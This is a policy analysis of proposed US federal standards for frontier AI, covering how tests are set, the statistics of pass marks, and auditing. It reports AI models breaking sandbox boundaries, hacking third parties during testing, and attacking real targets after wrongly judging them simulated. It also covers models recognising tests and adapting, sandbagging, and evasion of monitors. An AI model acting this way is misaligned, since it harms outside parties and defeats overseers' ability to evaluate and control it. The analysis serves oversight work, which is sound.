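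Relying on classified expertise makes it harder to write the "transparent" standards Cantwell wants. Suppose groups trying to build a weapon usually fail at one particular step. A good test would check whether a model can help with that step, but publishing its questions would show them where to focus. NIST could publish the general requirement and the testing procedure, and keep the questions and some of the pass marks in a classified annex. Developers would then need staff with security clearances to find out why a model had failed.

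### Standards written by the government

The best reason to have the government write the standards is that developers have a conflict of interest. In its earlier paper on federal legislation, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that those who might benefit from weak oversight "cannot write the rules that bind them", and that developers have backslid on their own safety commitments over the past year. A two-month delay can cost a developer a lot of revenue, while most of the harm from an unsafe release would fall on other people. NIST gains nothing from an early launch. It could also hold every developer to the same test, so that auditors' verdicts on different companies' models would be comparable.

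However, NIST is not entirely neutral. Its mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness (House Science Committee, 2026), and in its budget slides it justifies CAISI's increase by citing the need for American "technological and marketplace dominance". The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double role, promoting nuclear power while regulating its safety. After years of criticism that the commission was too easy on the industry, Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a separate agency. A bill based on Cantwell's framework could reduce the problem by making safety the explicit purpose of the standards and protecting the people who write them from dismissal without cause.

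The biggest drawback of having the government write the standards is that it works slowly, while developers release new models every few months. NIST took two years to produce the AI Risk Management Framework after Congress ordered it, and the framework is voluntary. Its first standards for encryption that can withstand quantum computers took about eight years, although the long public contest gave cryptographers time to break several weak candidates. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in a critique of OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, gives an example from elsewhere in the government: four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident.

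*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* gives federal agencies six months to produce its hazard scale. Judging by NIST's record, that would be enough for a rough first version at best. A rough version, such as a short list of required tests and minimum security measures, might still be worth having if the agencies could revise it quickly.

The Washington Examiner's *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court* suggests that Congress set durable principles in the statute and direct NIST to develop the testing methods. Legislators would then not have to pass a new law whenever a test went out of date.

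Government scientists know more than any AI company about nuclear weapons, but the companies know more about how their own agents behave, including how often they try to get around restrictions. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control or self-improvement, and that OpenAI would have CAISI develop them later with the companies it evaluates. Cantwell's NIST experts would probably need the companies' help too. Developers would therefore influence the standards even if federal employees wrote them.

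### Standards written by industry or licensed private bodies

The White House would leave much more to industry. In its legislative recommendations of March 2026, it said that Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", and instead favoured existing regulators and industry-led standards, according to ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026). ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, coordinates private standards in the United States. Cantwell could say that she isn't proposing a new body, because NIST already exists, but giving NIST power over private developers would clearly go against the recommendation.

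Private standards have a better record than their critics often acknowledge. In 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a code for steam boilers, which had been exploding and killing people. States wrote the code into law, and the federal nuclear regulator now cites the society's standards in its rules. The society's experts understood boilers better than any legislature, and could update the code without waiting for new legislation.

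Boilers failed often and visibly, so engineers could examine the wreckage, and insurers who paid for the damage had a reason to demand strict rules. A frontier AI catastrophe, by contrast, might happen once, after a weak standard had appeared to work for years. Private standards are therefore more promising for common failures, such as agents exceeding their permissions, than for rare ones, such as a model helping someone cause a pandemic.

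Private organizations already help build the government's tests. In October, Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, published a benchmark for chemistry risks under a partnership with CAISI, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports. This saves a small office a lot of work, but experts with no stake in the results are hard to find. Meta, for example, develops its own models and bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. If NIST used a private benchmark in a binding standard, it should at least have people with no ties to a developer check the questions.

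The FRONTIER Act would give private bodies a larger role. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that the Commerce Department would set the qualifications for independent verification organisations, licensed private bodies that assess developers. Each very large developer would choose one to judge whether the developer's own safety policy and safeguards were adequate to achieve "acceptable" mitigation of catastrophic risk. If the government left "acceptable" vague, the verifier would in practice decide how much risk the public has to bear, even though it would not formally write rules.

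Sexton gives the best case for this arrangement. Verifiers would work for the developers and could balance safety against market pressures, and handing decisions to an outside body could protect those decisions from White House interference. Several verifiers could also try different methods at once, which is valuable while nobody knows which is best. However, Sexton warns that because developers pay them, verifiers could become rubber stamps. Credit rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of mortgage securities paid them for ratings and they gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Verifiers would also have more trouble than a government agency getting classified information, which is a serious handicap in judging weapons risks.

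### Company policies above a federal minimum

Under a compromise, developers would write their own safety policies and the government would set a minimum that every policy must meet. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from August 2026, develops this idea in the most detail. It would apply to developers that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 operations.

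Each developer would publish a policy covering weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and autonomy (including loss of control). For each danger, the policy would state how the developer tests for it, why the tests are sufficient, what results would trigger a response, and when the developer would notify the government. The state laws already require developers to publish policies but, as ARI points out, don't guarantee that the policies are adequate.

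A federal regulator would then set the minimum and revise it on a fixed cycle, using the companies' published commitments, CAISI's technical analysis, independent research and government examiners' findings. For example, one developer might require two employees to approve any copying of a model's weights, while another might require only one manager's approval. If the examiners found that double approval prevented theft with little added burden, the regulator could require it of every developer in the next cycle. Private verifiers might eventually help with inspections but would have no part in writing or interpreting the standards.

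ARI would not let the minimum fall from one cycle to the next. The regulator could relax a technical requirement if safety research made it unnecessary, but only if the public's margin of safety stayed at least as large. This rule would stop companies from weakening their promises whenever a competitor pulled ahead. It could also keep bad requirements in place, because the regulator would have to show that dropping a useless test didn't reduce the margin of safety, which nobody can yet measure well.

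The blueprint does well on expertise and fairly well on speed. A developer could change its policy as soon as it discovered a new danger, without waiting for NIST. If a danger emerged that neither the policy nor the minimum covered, the government could order a temporary halt. The halt would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Cantwell's framework could adopt the same arrangement, since regular updates to the standards would be too slow if a model suddenly turned out to be dangerous.

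Conflict of interest is a smaller problem here than under self-regulation, but it doesn't disappear. If the regulator builds the next minimum partly from what companies have promised, each company has a reason to promise less, or to keep quiet about an expensive safeguard that works. ARI answers that the regulator would use its own judgment rather than simply average industry practice. That answer holds only if the regulator has enough skilled staff to know when a company could do better, so ARI asks for dedicated funding and hiring authority.

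Congress could have different bodies write the standards for different dangers. NIST and the National Laboratories could write the weapons standards, because the government has the relevant knowledge and can keep the sensitive parts secret. Most of the evidence on loss of control and self-improvement is inside the companies, so a federal minimum for company policies looks like the better start there, and NIST could replace it with detailed standards as the tests improve. This approach would fit Cantwell's demand for enforceable federal standards. It would also give CAISI less to write in the first year, though still more than it could manage on $10 million.

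## Can the dangers be measured well enough to set a pass mark?

Cantwell asks for "measurable" standards, and NIST could meet that request with performance standards or process standards. A performance standard sets a result that the model must achieve, such as crossing the boundary of its sandbox in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. A process standard sets steps that the developer must carry out and document, such as attacking its own safeguards before release and explaining what it found. Carmakers meet a performance standard when the forces on a crash-test dummy stay below a limit. American seafood processors follow a federal process standard that requires them to identify where contamination could occur, monitor those points and keep records.

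To set a performance standard, NIST would need a test that gives similar results when someone else repeats it and that predicts how the model will behave after release. It would also need a reason for choosing a particular pass mark. For a process standard, NIST would only need to know which steps tend to uncover or reduce danger, and an auditor could check whether the developer took them. But a developer could take every step and still release a dangerous model.

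The FRONTIER Act relies mostly on process requirements. Rep. Trahan's office says large developers would have to write, follow and publish a policy covering their thresholds for catastrophic risk, the security of their model weights, and their response to incidents. Cantwell wants an auditor to confirm that the model itself meets the standards, which suggests her proposal would include at least some performance standards as well.

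### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose NIST allows a model to cross the boundary of its sandbox in at most 1 in 1,000 tasks. A tester runs the model on n independent tasks and sees no violation. A model with a true rate above zero could still produce this result by chance.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers usually rule out any p that would make such a record less than 5% likely, so the highest rate they can't rule out is the one at which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A hundred trials without a failure show only that the rate is probably below 3%, and it takes about 3,000 to show that it is probably below 1 in 1,000. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4,700 in total to support the same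 claim.

Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 is not very strict. A model that carried out a million tasks a day at that rate would cross the boundary 1,000 times a day. To show a rate below 1 in a million, the tester would need three million trials without a crossing. If each trial cost $20 in computing, the total would be $60 million, compared with $60,000 to show a rate below 1 in 1,000.

Aircraft engineers have the same problem on a larger scale. Regulators expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and nobody can fly a new design for that long before it enters service. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and add backups that fail independently. AI developers can also add backups, such as a second model that monitors the first, but two similar models may well miss the same things.

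NIST would also have to decide what happens after a failed test. A model whose true violation rate is at the limit of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a violation. If its developer could make trivial changes and retest, the model would have a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. A model with half that violation rate would fail a single test 78% of the time. A longer test that allows a few violations reduces both errors. With 20,000 tasks and up to 12 violations allowed, the model at the limit would pass about 4% of the time, and the safer one would fail about 21% of the time. NIST would still need to count every attempt, because retesting would raise the chance of passing this test too.

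### Tests that don't resemble real use

The 3/n bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the model's real work. Testers often write a few dozen scenarios and produce many variants of each. If a model behaves the same way in every variant, 3,000 runs based on 30 scenarios count as only 30 trials, and the bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. Real users also bring situations no tester thought of, and some users try to make the model misbehave.

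Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often it used credentials or files from outside. It did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). The difference between the two Mythos models is large enough to make the test useful for comparing them.

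The test is much less useful for setting a pass mark. Its weakened sandbox makes violations easier, so 3.1% could overstate the danger in ordinary use, although real computer systems also offer opportunities for violations that the test lacks. Mythos 5.2 would have passed under a 5% limit and Mythos 5 would have failed, but both would have failed under a 1% limit. To choose between those limits, NIST would need to know how the rate in the test relates to the chance of harm outside it, and nobody has established that yet.

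Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behavior harder to predict. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested a pre-release version. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as its developers intend. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often recognise tests too, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

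A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behavior. But in the worst case, it behaves perfectly whenever it considers this, which happens in 96% of trials. Only 120 of 3,000 clean trials would then be evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't consider the possibility. The upper bound for those situations would be 3/120, or 2.5%, which is 25 times the 0.1% that the tester would have calculated from all 3,000 trials.

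The effect is probably somewhere between none and this worst case, but developers have published little that would narrow it down. Anthropic had investigators examine the internal states of its models in transcripts of safety audits. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, the investigators linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A regulator needs that estimate more than it needs the 43% figure. NIST could require developers to run the same scenarios in more and less realistic versions and report how the model's behavior differs.

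Awareness of a test can also make behavior worse. In a July 2026 exercise, UK AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be between 11% and 35%.

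In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. They found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

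That advice implies that a regulator should trust failed tests more than passed ones. A failure shows that the model will do something dangerous under at least some conditions, and a model that mistakes a real situation for a simulation can do real damage. A pass is weaker evidence because the model may have recognised the test. Performance tests are therefore better for justifying a decision to block a release than for proving that a release is safe.

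More realistic tests would help, but they can also be dangerous to run. UK AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker would have. After the incident, it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring it introduced before resuming most of its evaluation work around October 1. Those controls make the tests safer but sometimes less realistic. A federal standard that required realistic tests without strong containment could cause the kind of incident it was meant to prevent.

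Experts disagree about how far the tests can be trusted. UK AISI interviewed 25 of them for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*. One dispute was over whether "honeypots", staged scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave, produce meaningful evidence about real use. The institute concluded that existing oversight methods largely work well for today's systems but depend on properties that may not last, such as models reasoning in readable text. Its researchers have since tracked these properties in pre-release tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

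### Which dangers have a usable test?

Test awareness affects some dangers more than others, and so does the difficulty of defining success.

| Danger | What testers can measure | What experts still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Whether a model breaks into a practice network | How much it would help against well-defended targets |
| Chemical, biological and other weapons | Knowledge, and help with harmless laboratory work | Whether the help would be enough to produce a weapon |
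| Escape from testing | How often a model crosses a sandbox's boundary | What it would do if it suspected no test |
| Automated improvement | Success on research tasks with checkable answers | How much AI speeds up a whole company's research |
| Loss of human control | Misbehavior in staged scenarios | Whether a model has dangerous tendencies that no scenario has revealed |

Cyber tests are the most mature because a model either retrieves the protected data or doesn't, so two testers will agree on the result. UK AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems in cyber, chemistry, biology and other areas, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so it can also compare each new model with many earlier ones.

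Testers can measure safeguards against misuse fairly well too. They time how long a team of experts needs to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* records that this time rose from minutes to several hours, roughly 40-fold, between two generations of models. NIST could turn this measure into a performance standard, such as requiring that a skilled team fail to find a universal jailbreak in 40 hours. The standard would have to specify the team's skills and tools, because the result would depend on them. Passing would show that a model resists jailbreaks, not that it is immune to them, since the AI Security Institute found some way around the safeguards of every system it tested.

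#### Biological weapons

A randomized trial is the best way to measure how much AI helps people with biological work. Hong and colleagues (2026) report one in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to do a set of tasks in a real laboratory, either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance.

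The result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but it doesn't show that they gave no help. Pooling the separate tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. AI could therefore have slightly hindered novices or more than doubled their success rate. So few novices complete the whole set of tasks that a trial would need more than 600 participants to have a good chance of detecting a doubling in the share who do.

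Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues tested mid-2025 models and published in February 2026. By September, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with Mythos 5.1, that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The findings are compatible because they concern different models, but they show how quickly a trial can go out of date. NIST can't reasonably hold each release for half a year while novices work through a laboratory course. It could instead fund occasional trials to learn which quick tests predict success in the laboratory, then use those tests for each new model.

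Anthropic's higher biological threshold shows that a company can collect many measurements and still have no pass mark. A model reaches the threshold if it can functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. Teams used Mythos 5.2 on hard scientific problems, and experts graded their reports. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 on feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have changed it. An auditor who had only those figures and no limit would have to rely on personal opinion to reach a verdict.

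#### Automated improvement

For AI that does AI research, the best-known measure is METR's "time horizon", the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. A legal limit could be written in that unit, but METR has struggled to keep its tests hard enough for the newest models. In March, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval was so wide because the model could do nearly everything in the test. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

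METR then added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human working times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error of that size would put the 27-hour model anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, so nobody could be sure whether it exceeded a legal limit of, for example, 40 hours.

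Each extra hour does not represent the same step in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Success on test tasks may also exaggerate what models achieve at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own internal use and 41 times as long as Google's.

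Research also involves judgment, such as choosing which question to study, which is hard to score. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models were near or just above METR's bar for this work, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

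METR has therefore relied partly on inside information. In its evaluation of Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) used a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher alongside its own tests. It had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have declared that it had crossed its threshold for automated research, but Anthropic disagrees. A more precise estimate would not settle that dispute unless the threshold itself were precise.

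#### Loss of human control

Assessments of loss of control depend most on judgment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its assessment of this danger on eight main claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Several of the conclusions use phrases such as "somewhat likely", and the stated limitations include that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report also explains that Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" rather than "very low" because incidents during cyber evaluations had made it less certain. An auditor could examine the evidence for each claim and look for gaps in the argument, but would have no measured rate to compare with a limit.

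### Would binding standards fix immature tests in law?

The main objection to binding standards now is that they would give legal force to tests that researchers may soon abandon. The past year offers two examples. A law that adopted METR's tasks in January would have relied on a nearly exhausted test by March. UK AISI routinely allowed internet access in its cyber tests in July but no longer does. Once a test determines whether a company may sell its product, the company has a strong incentive to train its models for that test, which can raise the score without making the models any safer. A bad test may be worse than none if customers and courts take a pass as proof of safety.

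Supporters of binding standards can reply that process standards avoid most of these measurement problems. NIST could require a developer to test for every danger on Cantwell's list, state beforehand which results would delay a release, report every run, and estimate how much the model's awareness of being tested affected the results. A developer can do all of that even with immature tests. The standards can also change. OpenAI wants institutions that can experiment and update standards as evidence comes in, which is close to Cantwell's request for regular updates.

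*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. NIST could treat its tests the same way. A pass mark might expire after a year, or as soon as the best models came close to the maximum score, unless NIST renewed it.

Process standards address the worry about frozen tests but have a weakness of their own. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and process standards encourage this because paperwork is easier to check than safety. Developers who choose their own thresholds can also choose lenient ones. The federal minimum that ARI (2026) proposes for company safety policies would limit that freedom, but someone would still have to decide what is adequate for each danger, which is a milder form of the pass-mark problem.

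Frequent updates also create problems for developers, who may spend many months preparing a model. If NIST changed the tests every quarter, the model would have to meet requirements that did not exist when the work began. A notice period would help, with an exception for newly discovered dangers.

Still, waiting for the science to mature is not obviously safer. The objection depends on tests improving if legislators give researchers time, which may happen for biology. But models are getting better at recognising tests, so evidence about loss of control could be less reliable in two years than it is now. NIST would then have missed the period when its measurements were easiest to interpret.

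The most defensible plan is to set performance standards for safeguards first. An auditor can time how long operators take to stop a thousand agents, for instance, without relying on the model's good behavior. For the dangers themselves, NIST could use test results as a reason to stop a release but never as sufficient reason to allow one. If the published limit on the sandbox test had been 5%, for example, Anthropic would have had to fix the problem or add stronger containment before releasing Mythos 5, which scored 39%. Mythos 5.2, at 3.1%, would still have had to go through the rest of the review.

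## How would compliance be checked and enforced?

The table shows how Cantwell's plan would apply to a hypothetical model that NIST's standards cover. Its developer is still training it and hopes to release it in six months. The table separates the framework, as the Senate Commerce Committee published it and Roll Call summarised it, from what the anonymous committee aide told Roll Call.

| Step | Stated in the framework | Suggested by the aide | Undecided |
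|---|---|---|---|
| Training and internal use | Standards cover "development and deployment" | Nothing | Whether anyone independent checks compliance at this stage, ahead of the audit |
| Testing | Government and independent experts test the model continually | National security experts test for weapons risks, and outside groups test for deception and escape | When testing starts, and who tests for cyberattacks |
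| Audit | An independent audit must confirm, before release, that the model meets the standards | Nothing | Who accredits, chooses and pays the auditor, and what happens if the audit runs late |
| After release | Testing is continuous | Nothing | What happens if testers find a new danger |
| Disclosure | The developer tells the public about potential risks and how it reduces them | Nothing | How much detail it may withhold |
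| Incident reports | The developer reports safety incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement" | Nothing | Who receives the reports, how soon, and what "unsafe" means |
| Penalties | There will be "consequences" | Civil or criminal penalties, depending on the violation | Their size, and which agency imposes them |

### Training and internal use

The developer's own staff will use the model long before customers do. They will have it write code and run experiments, often with access to the company's computers. Harm can start during this internal use, as it did when agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) lists disclosures that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked third parties during testing.

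Cantwell's standards would apply to "development and deployment", but her audit requirement would apply only to release. Read literally, the proposal would require developers to follow the standards from the start of training but would not require an audit until the model was nearly finished. "Deployment" is also ambiguous, because engineers use it both for releasing a model to the public and for giving it to colleagues.

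Two of the dangers on her list, agents escaping from testing environments and automated improvement, suggest that she means to cover internal use. Such escapes happen mostly before release, and automated improvement happens mainly inside the company, where a model can reach the training code and computing power. Standards that ignored internal use would miss most of both. A bill should still mention internal use explicitly, and it could borrow wording from the FRONTIER Act, which requires a developer's safety policy to cover "internal-use decisions", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

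In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". But a full audit before every internal use would be impractical, because a developer saves many versions of a model during one training run and its researchers may try several in a week.

Brundage and colleagues propose the more workable approach of auditing the whole company as well as its individual models. They warn that an auditor who tests one component in isolation may wrongly conclude that the whole organisation is safe. Before training began, an auditor could inspect the hypothetical developer's sandboxes, access controls and procedure for halting agents. A shorter check could follow when the model first received broad permissions on the developer's network. Such inspections might have found the weakness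 that the agents exploited in July.

### Testing by government and outside experts

The aide's division of labor depends on who has the relevant knowledge. Weapons tests draw on classified information. Testing whether an agent deceives its operators or escapes its environment requires experience with AI agents, which outside groups have and many weapons scientists lack.

The aide gave no example for cyberattacks, where knowledge is more evenly spread between government and industry. Private security firms see attacks on companies every day, while intelligence agencies know more about what hostile states can do. At the July hearing, Cantwell named cybersecurity as one of the fields where federal experts should lead, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

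Dividing the tests this way makes it harder to notice when a model is hiding a dangerous ability. A model might deliberately do badly on a biology test, which researchers call "sandbagging". Biologists at a National Laboratory could accept the low score as accurate, while the specialists in deception might lack the clearance to see the questions. Someone would have to look at both sets of results. CAISI could do this if it had enough cleared staff, and a bill should probably give it the job by name.

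### What the auditor would need to see

Testers measure what a model does. An auditor decides whether their results and the developer's records show that the developer has met the standards. The auditor might find, for example, that the model passed every test but that the developer later switched off a safeguard.

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors need secure access to information that companies do not publish, including the model's internal workings, the training process, records of how the company allocates its computing power, and interviews with staff. They distinguish four levels of assurance, which depend on how much an auditor has to take on trust:

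- At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly speak to the properties of a particular system.
- At level 2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the whole company.
- At level 3, they take still less for granted, but the methods are not yet feasible.
- At level 4, which is not feasible yet either, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

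Suppose the developer says its monitoring system blocks 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon. A level 1 auditor might read the developer's test results and try some attacks. A level 2 auditor might also examine the raw logs, ask engineers which results they left out, and check that the monitor runs on every version of the product. If the developer had falsified the logs skilfully, both auditors could still miss it.

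This is a problem for Cantwell's requirement that an audit "confirm" that a model meets the standards. Confirmation in the strictest sense would require level 4, which nobody can provide. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Requiring level 2 by law would be demanding but realistic. Level 2 audits would still depend partly on honest records, so the law would need heavy penalties for lying to an auditor and protection for employees who report it.

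Companies have good reason to worry about giving auditors access, because a leaked training method or stolen model weights could cost them far more than the audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. That seems less promising for now, because the auditors would have to check that the company had not influenced the summaries and that they were accurate.

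Access is of little use if the law has auditors check the wrong things. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. It covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces a person's judgment, and employers decide whether theirs does. Cantwell's audit could fail in the same way if developers decided which of their models were covered, or if the auditor examined finished models but not the company's sandboxes.

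### Who would accredit, choose and pay the auditor?

Cantwell requires the auditor to be "independent" but does not say what that means. The simplest arrangement would be for the developer to hire the auditor, as public companies do for their accounts. The auditor would then have the same reason to please its client as the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million consulting for it. Enron collapsed the next year, after the public learned that it had hidden large debts.

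Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit body that inspects auditors and can bar them from the work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with standards approved by the government. They would let companies go on paying their auditors at first, but would require disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between a developer and an auditor. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have some stake in a private auditing industry, though the strict rules they propose for it make the conflict less troubling.

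The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further and would take the choice of auditor away from developers. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, assign them to audits, and pay for the system with fees from companies that opted in. The paper's case for using private auditors is partly that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, so an agency that did all the assessments itself would be more exposed to partisan pressure.

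The weakness of an opt-in fee is that a developer expecting a bad audit could stay out, just as it could leave CAISI's voluntary testing. Cantwell's plan would remove this problem, because a developer that needed an audit before release could not avoid the clearinghouse or its fee. Nuclear power is a precedent for compulsory fees. The federal regulator recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and those companies don't choose their inspectors.

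A pooled fund could pay assessors without tying their pay to their findings, and it wouldn't require a new federal body. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a fund for assessors who have a record of "red-teaming", or attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and strong security of their own. The plan also calls for checks such as the "four-eyes principle", under which two people must approve a decision. But if donors can leave the fund, it has the same weakness as an opt-in fee.

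The government could also do the audits itself. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with only about five frontier labs, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch. This would be the neatest solution if CAISI had enough staff and protection from political pressure, but it currently has neither. The clearinghouse therefore looks like the best fit for Cantwell's plan. It would let several private groups try different methods without letting developers reward the most lenient one with more work.

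### Too few auditors

The shortage of qualified people predates the proposal. *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), from NTIA, another Commerce Department agency, reported that commenters saw too few workers to evaluate AI systems, too little funding, and too little access to data and computing power.

Demand for audits has grown since then. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The six companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). A federal audit requirement would make all of them rely on the same small pool of experts.

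A rough calculation suggests the plan would need about 40 full-time auditors. If five developers each released six covered models a year, there would be 30 audits, and if each audit took ten people six weeks, the total would be 1,800 person-weeks. That is manageable for a national program, although it is as many people as CAISI's whole budget would pay for.

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a new model, because developers change safeguards, add tools and fine-tune models between major releases. If each of the 30 models had four updates that needed a full audit, the program would need 200 auditors instead of 40. Congress could limit this number by requiring a full audit only for major changes and a shorter review for the rest. It would have to define a major change carefully, since a small update that gives an agent access to the internet may add more danger than months of further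 training.

Even 40 auditors would be hard to find, because each team needs people who understand biology, computer security and the behavior of AI agents, and developers can pay such people more. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditing organisations form consortia or hire subcontractors to cover the gaps. They also suggest tiered accreditation with endorsements for particular specialties, so that a group excellent at testing sandboxes could qualify for that work without employing a virologist.

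### What if the audit runs late?

The auditor of the hypothetical model might need another two months. If the law banned release until the audit was complete, the developer would lose revenue through no fault of its own, and a shortage of auditors could cause an unintended moratorium. The delay might be acceptable for a model with clear warning signs, but it would be hard to justify for one that had passed every test so far.

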